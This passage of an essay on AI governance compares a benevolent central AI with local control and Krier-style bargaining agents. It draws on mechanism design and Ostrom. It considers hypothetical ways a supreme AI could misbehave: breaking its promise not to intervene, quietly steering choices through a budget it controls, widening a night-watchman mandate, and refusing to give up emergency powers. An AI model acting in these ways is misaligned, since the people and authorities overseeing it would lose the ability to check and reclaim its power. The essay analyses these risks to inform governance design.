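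The reason is that a centre that wants the dates close together will compromise, and people who expect a compromise exaggerate. If the first town wants its holiday ten days later than usual and the second is happy with the usual date, a centre with *δ* = 1 will move the first town's holiday six days later and the second's four days later. The first town would like more than six, so it has a reason to claim more than ten. The more coordination matters, the more the centre compromises and the worse the exaggeration becomes. When the towns communicate with each other instead, they have less need to exaggerate as coordination matters more, because each pays more attention to what the other plans to do.

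When *δ* is 0.1, a town that puts 60% of the weight on itself would like the centre to overestimate its needs by 3% and its neighbour to overestimate them by 41%. When *δ* is 10, those figures are 19% and 21%. The centre then still gets slightly better information than the neighbour does, but local control has the advantage because each town knows its own needs exactly when it makes its own decision.

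Local control has only a small edge here. When *δ* is 1 and towns put 60% of the weight on themselves, the formulas of Alonso and colleagues imply that losses are 5.4% above the fully informed ideal if the centre decides and 4.9% above if the towns do. If the towns care only about themselves, losses are 15% above the ideal under the centre and 25% above under local control. A benevolent centre therefore gains more by taking over from selfish towns than it loses by taking over from considerate ones, but it would need to know which kind it was dealing with.

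Alonso and colleagues note that in 1923 Alfred Sloan set up a committee at General Motors where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas. Each division's manager stayed in charge, and Sloan thought the arrangement worked well. This is a single case reported by the man responsible, so it shows that this kind of coordination can work, but not how often it does.

The result about the towns also depends on the centre being unable to commit in advance to a rule for using the towns' reports. If it could, the revelation principle would apply and central control would never be worse than delegation. So a central AI that people could rely on to keep its promises would have less need to delegate decisions.

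### A promise with no outside enforcer

Benevolence makes it harder for a central AI to keep a promise not to intervene when intervening would help people. Suppose the AI has promised to let towns choose their own holidays, and one town picks a date that will leave its farmers short of help at harvest. Overruling the town would do some good immediately, but other towns would later conclude that their decisions weren't really theirs and stop thinking hard about them.

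Say that overruling gains 5 now and costs 1 in lost local effort every year from next year on. If the AI values each year at a fraction *f* of the year before, it will keep its promise when

*f*/(1 − *f*) ≥ 5

so *f* must be at least 5/6, or about 83%. A patient AI would pass this test easily. If overruling would gain 500, however, *f* must be above 99.8%. Concern for its reputation would therefore keep the AI out of small matters much more reliably than large ones. People might be glad of this in a flood, but less so if the AI thought their religion was the large matter. Reputation also protects only against interference that people can see, and an AI that ran the budget could quietly make one choice cheaper than another.

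A centre can also make it hard for itself to take back a decision it has delegated. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which a subordinate may act without permission, and the boss can stop him afterwards only with great difficulty, so she intervenes only when a great deal is at stake. Their political example is a president, whom a legislature can remove only by impeachment. An AI could similarly agree to win a vote and pay compensation before overruling a town. But somebody would have to enforce that agreement, which would be hard because a supreme AI controls the police.

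Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, written in a personal capacity while he led a policy team at Google DeepMind, discusses this problem in governments. Krier takes from Acemoglu the point that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it, because no outside authority can enforce a contract with the sovereign. He hopes that public records and automatic audits would discourage governments from breaking their word. That should help against politicians who fear an election or a court, but a supreme AI would have neither to fear. Its designers could try to make it unable to break certain promises. People would then have to rely on their ability to check the design, and an AI that couldn't break its word might have to let a town make a fatal mistake.

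### A night watchman

Giving the AI only one job makes the promise simpler. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that a leading power, or a coalition of them, build a superhuman AI whose only task is to keep world peace. The name echoes the night-watchman state of political philosophy, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The proposal is meant for a world in which countries such as the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, war looks possible, and the change from human decisions to superintelligence takes only a year or two.

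Such an AI would presumably have to stop anyone from seizing power by force, building a rival superintelligence or releasing a weapon that could kill millions. These dangers have sharp thresholds, so under Weitzman's rule orders would work better than prices. The AI would leave schools, holidays and dinners to the people concerned, who could use their own knowledge without reporting it. It would still need some judgement, because a laboratory that buys dangerous germs may be making a vaccine.

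Final power would lie with the AI, and before that with whoever wrote its instructions. The main worry is that its job would grow. Suppose a country builds a dam that leaves its downstream neighbour short of water, and the neighbour threatens to bomb it. If the AI forbids only the bombing, it has in effect given the river to the upstream country. If it also decides how much water the dam must release, it has become a judge of water rights, and for similar reasons it would soon be asked to settle disputes about fish, borders and trade. Even an AI that did nothing but prevent attacks would therefore favour whoever was ahead when it took over. States that expected to lose out would have a strong reason to refuse the arrangement, and few great powers would willingly give up the option of war.

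The proposal reduces the knowledge problem more than the problem of power. An AI strong enough to stop every army could also do almost anything else. Its narrow task is a promise about how it will use that strength, and is as hard to trust as any other such promise.

### Bargaining through personal agents

Krier would rather have people settle most conflicts among themselves. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal over an externality (an effect of a choice on people who had no part in making it) if bargaining were cheap. In practice they seldom do, because finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal costs too much. Krier thinks personal AI agents could cut those costs enormously. Each agent would learn what its owner cares about and bargain on their behalf with millions of other agents.

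One of his examples is a delivery truck choosing a route. Say a detour would cost $4 and each of the 30 households on a street asks 10 cents to put up with the fumes. The total is $3, so the truck's agent pays and the truck drives through. If one household has a child with asthma and asks $2, the total rises to $4.90 and the truck takes the detour. Nobody at a centre needs to know about the asthma, and the household only has to tell its own agent. The agents could charge nothing to a woman in labour on her way to hospital.

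The scheme makes good use of local knowledge, but making bargaining easier doesn't make people honest. Krier discusses homeowners who could hold out for more money from a developer. He suggests that each privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and claims that overstating it wouldn't raise anyone's payment. That depends on how the software sets the price. If three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and everybody gets the highest figure entered, the third owner can enter $45,000 and get it if the developer is willing to pay. Owners gain nothing by overstating if the developer names a price before seeing the figures, but an offer of $25,000 each would then fail even if he would have gone to $30,000. Faster agents don't remove this difficulty, which is the same one that stopped Peter from buying some pianos.

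Krier's other remedy is a tax on whatever value an owner claims, which would make it expensive to claim $10 million to block a building. But the tax would fall on sincere claims as well as bluffs, so a widow who truly wouldn't leave her home for less than a fortune would have to pay for saying so. A reader of the essay raised a related worry, that effort can be a useful signal. AI has made it easy to send hundreds of tailored job applications, and employers find it harder to see who really wants the job. Similarly, if complaining about a truck takes no effort, many agents may complain for owners who barely mind.

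Unequal bargaining power is a more serious objection. A poor family might accept 50 cents to put up with the same coughing that a rich family wouldn't accept for $20, so the truck would take the poor family's street. Krier concedes that a poor farmer may sell the right to pollute his land because he needs the cash, and that the outcome depends on who initially holds the right. He proposes providing agents free to people who can't afford them, forming coalitions that let thousands of residents bargain as one, and giving people equal votes on some community decisions. These measures would help people bargain skilfully, but a poor person with a good agent would still be short of money.

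Weitzman (1974), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity...*, shows how to judge where the objection matters. Prices are better than rationing at getting a scarce good to the neediest when needs vary widely and incomes are fairly equal, while rationing is better when needs are similar or incomes are very unequal. Krier's agents are therefore much better suited to a noise dispute between two similar households than to a deal over clean drinking water between a mining company and a poor village. For essential goods, a benevolent AI could hand out a separate currency according to need, as Feeding America does.

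Krier's scheme leaves final power with the state. Law and democratic politics would decide who starts with which rights, and courts would make a company pay what its agent agreed to. The state would also forbid agents from helping with crimes and protect people from anyone planning to release a pathogen, since such a person isn't looking for a deal. A benevolent AI could take over the state's role while people's agents did the bargaining, but the scheme would then require the same trust in the ruler as the night watchman does.

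### Overlapping centres

Krier also draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation by their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey, who drew lots for fishing sites each September. Every day each boat moved one site to the east, and from January they moved west. Every boat got a turn at the best sites, and a fisherman who found someone else on his site on a good day had good reason to protest. The rules used what the fishermen knew about the fish without any official having to learn it.

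Ostrom called a system polycentric if it had many overlapping, formally independent centres of decision. A village might settle whose turn it is to fish, a regional council might limit the total catch, and a court might hear disputes between them. AI could help at each level, for instance by forecasting fish stocks for the council, but no person, institution or AI would have final power over everything. Ostrom found that lasting local arrangements usually needed outside authorities to respect people's right to make their own rules, and a supreme AI that respected this right could later stop doing so.

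Local rules don't always emerge. Ostrom also described fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir where people never solved the problem Alanya had solved. Agreement is harder still between countries that pollute one another. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, extended the rule about prices and orders to such cases. If the uncertainties in different places are independent, each government can choose between a price and an order by considering only its own costs and benefits. Governments therefore needn't all use the same instrument, which removes one reason for a central authority. The main reason remains, because a government that counts only its own benefits will still clean up too little.

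The other serious objection is that overlapping centres may respond too slowly. Suppose the number of people infected with a new disease doubles every three days. If a central AI closes the affected airports after three days, one case has become two. If a dozen authorities take a month to agree, it has become 1,024. Their AIs might negotiate much faster, but the governments might still disagree about who should bear the cost. On the other hand, a mistaken order from one centre would close every airport at once, leaving none open to test whether the closures were necessary.

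The authorities could agree in advance on a trigger that gives one AI emergency powers for thirty days, after which the powers lapse unless most of the authorities vote to renew them. This would combine a quick central order with local control over how long it lasts. But the authorities would need to keep enough strength, such as their own police and control of their ports, to take the powers back if the AI refused to give them up, which they couldn't do against a singleton.
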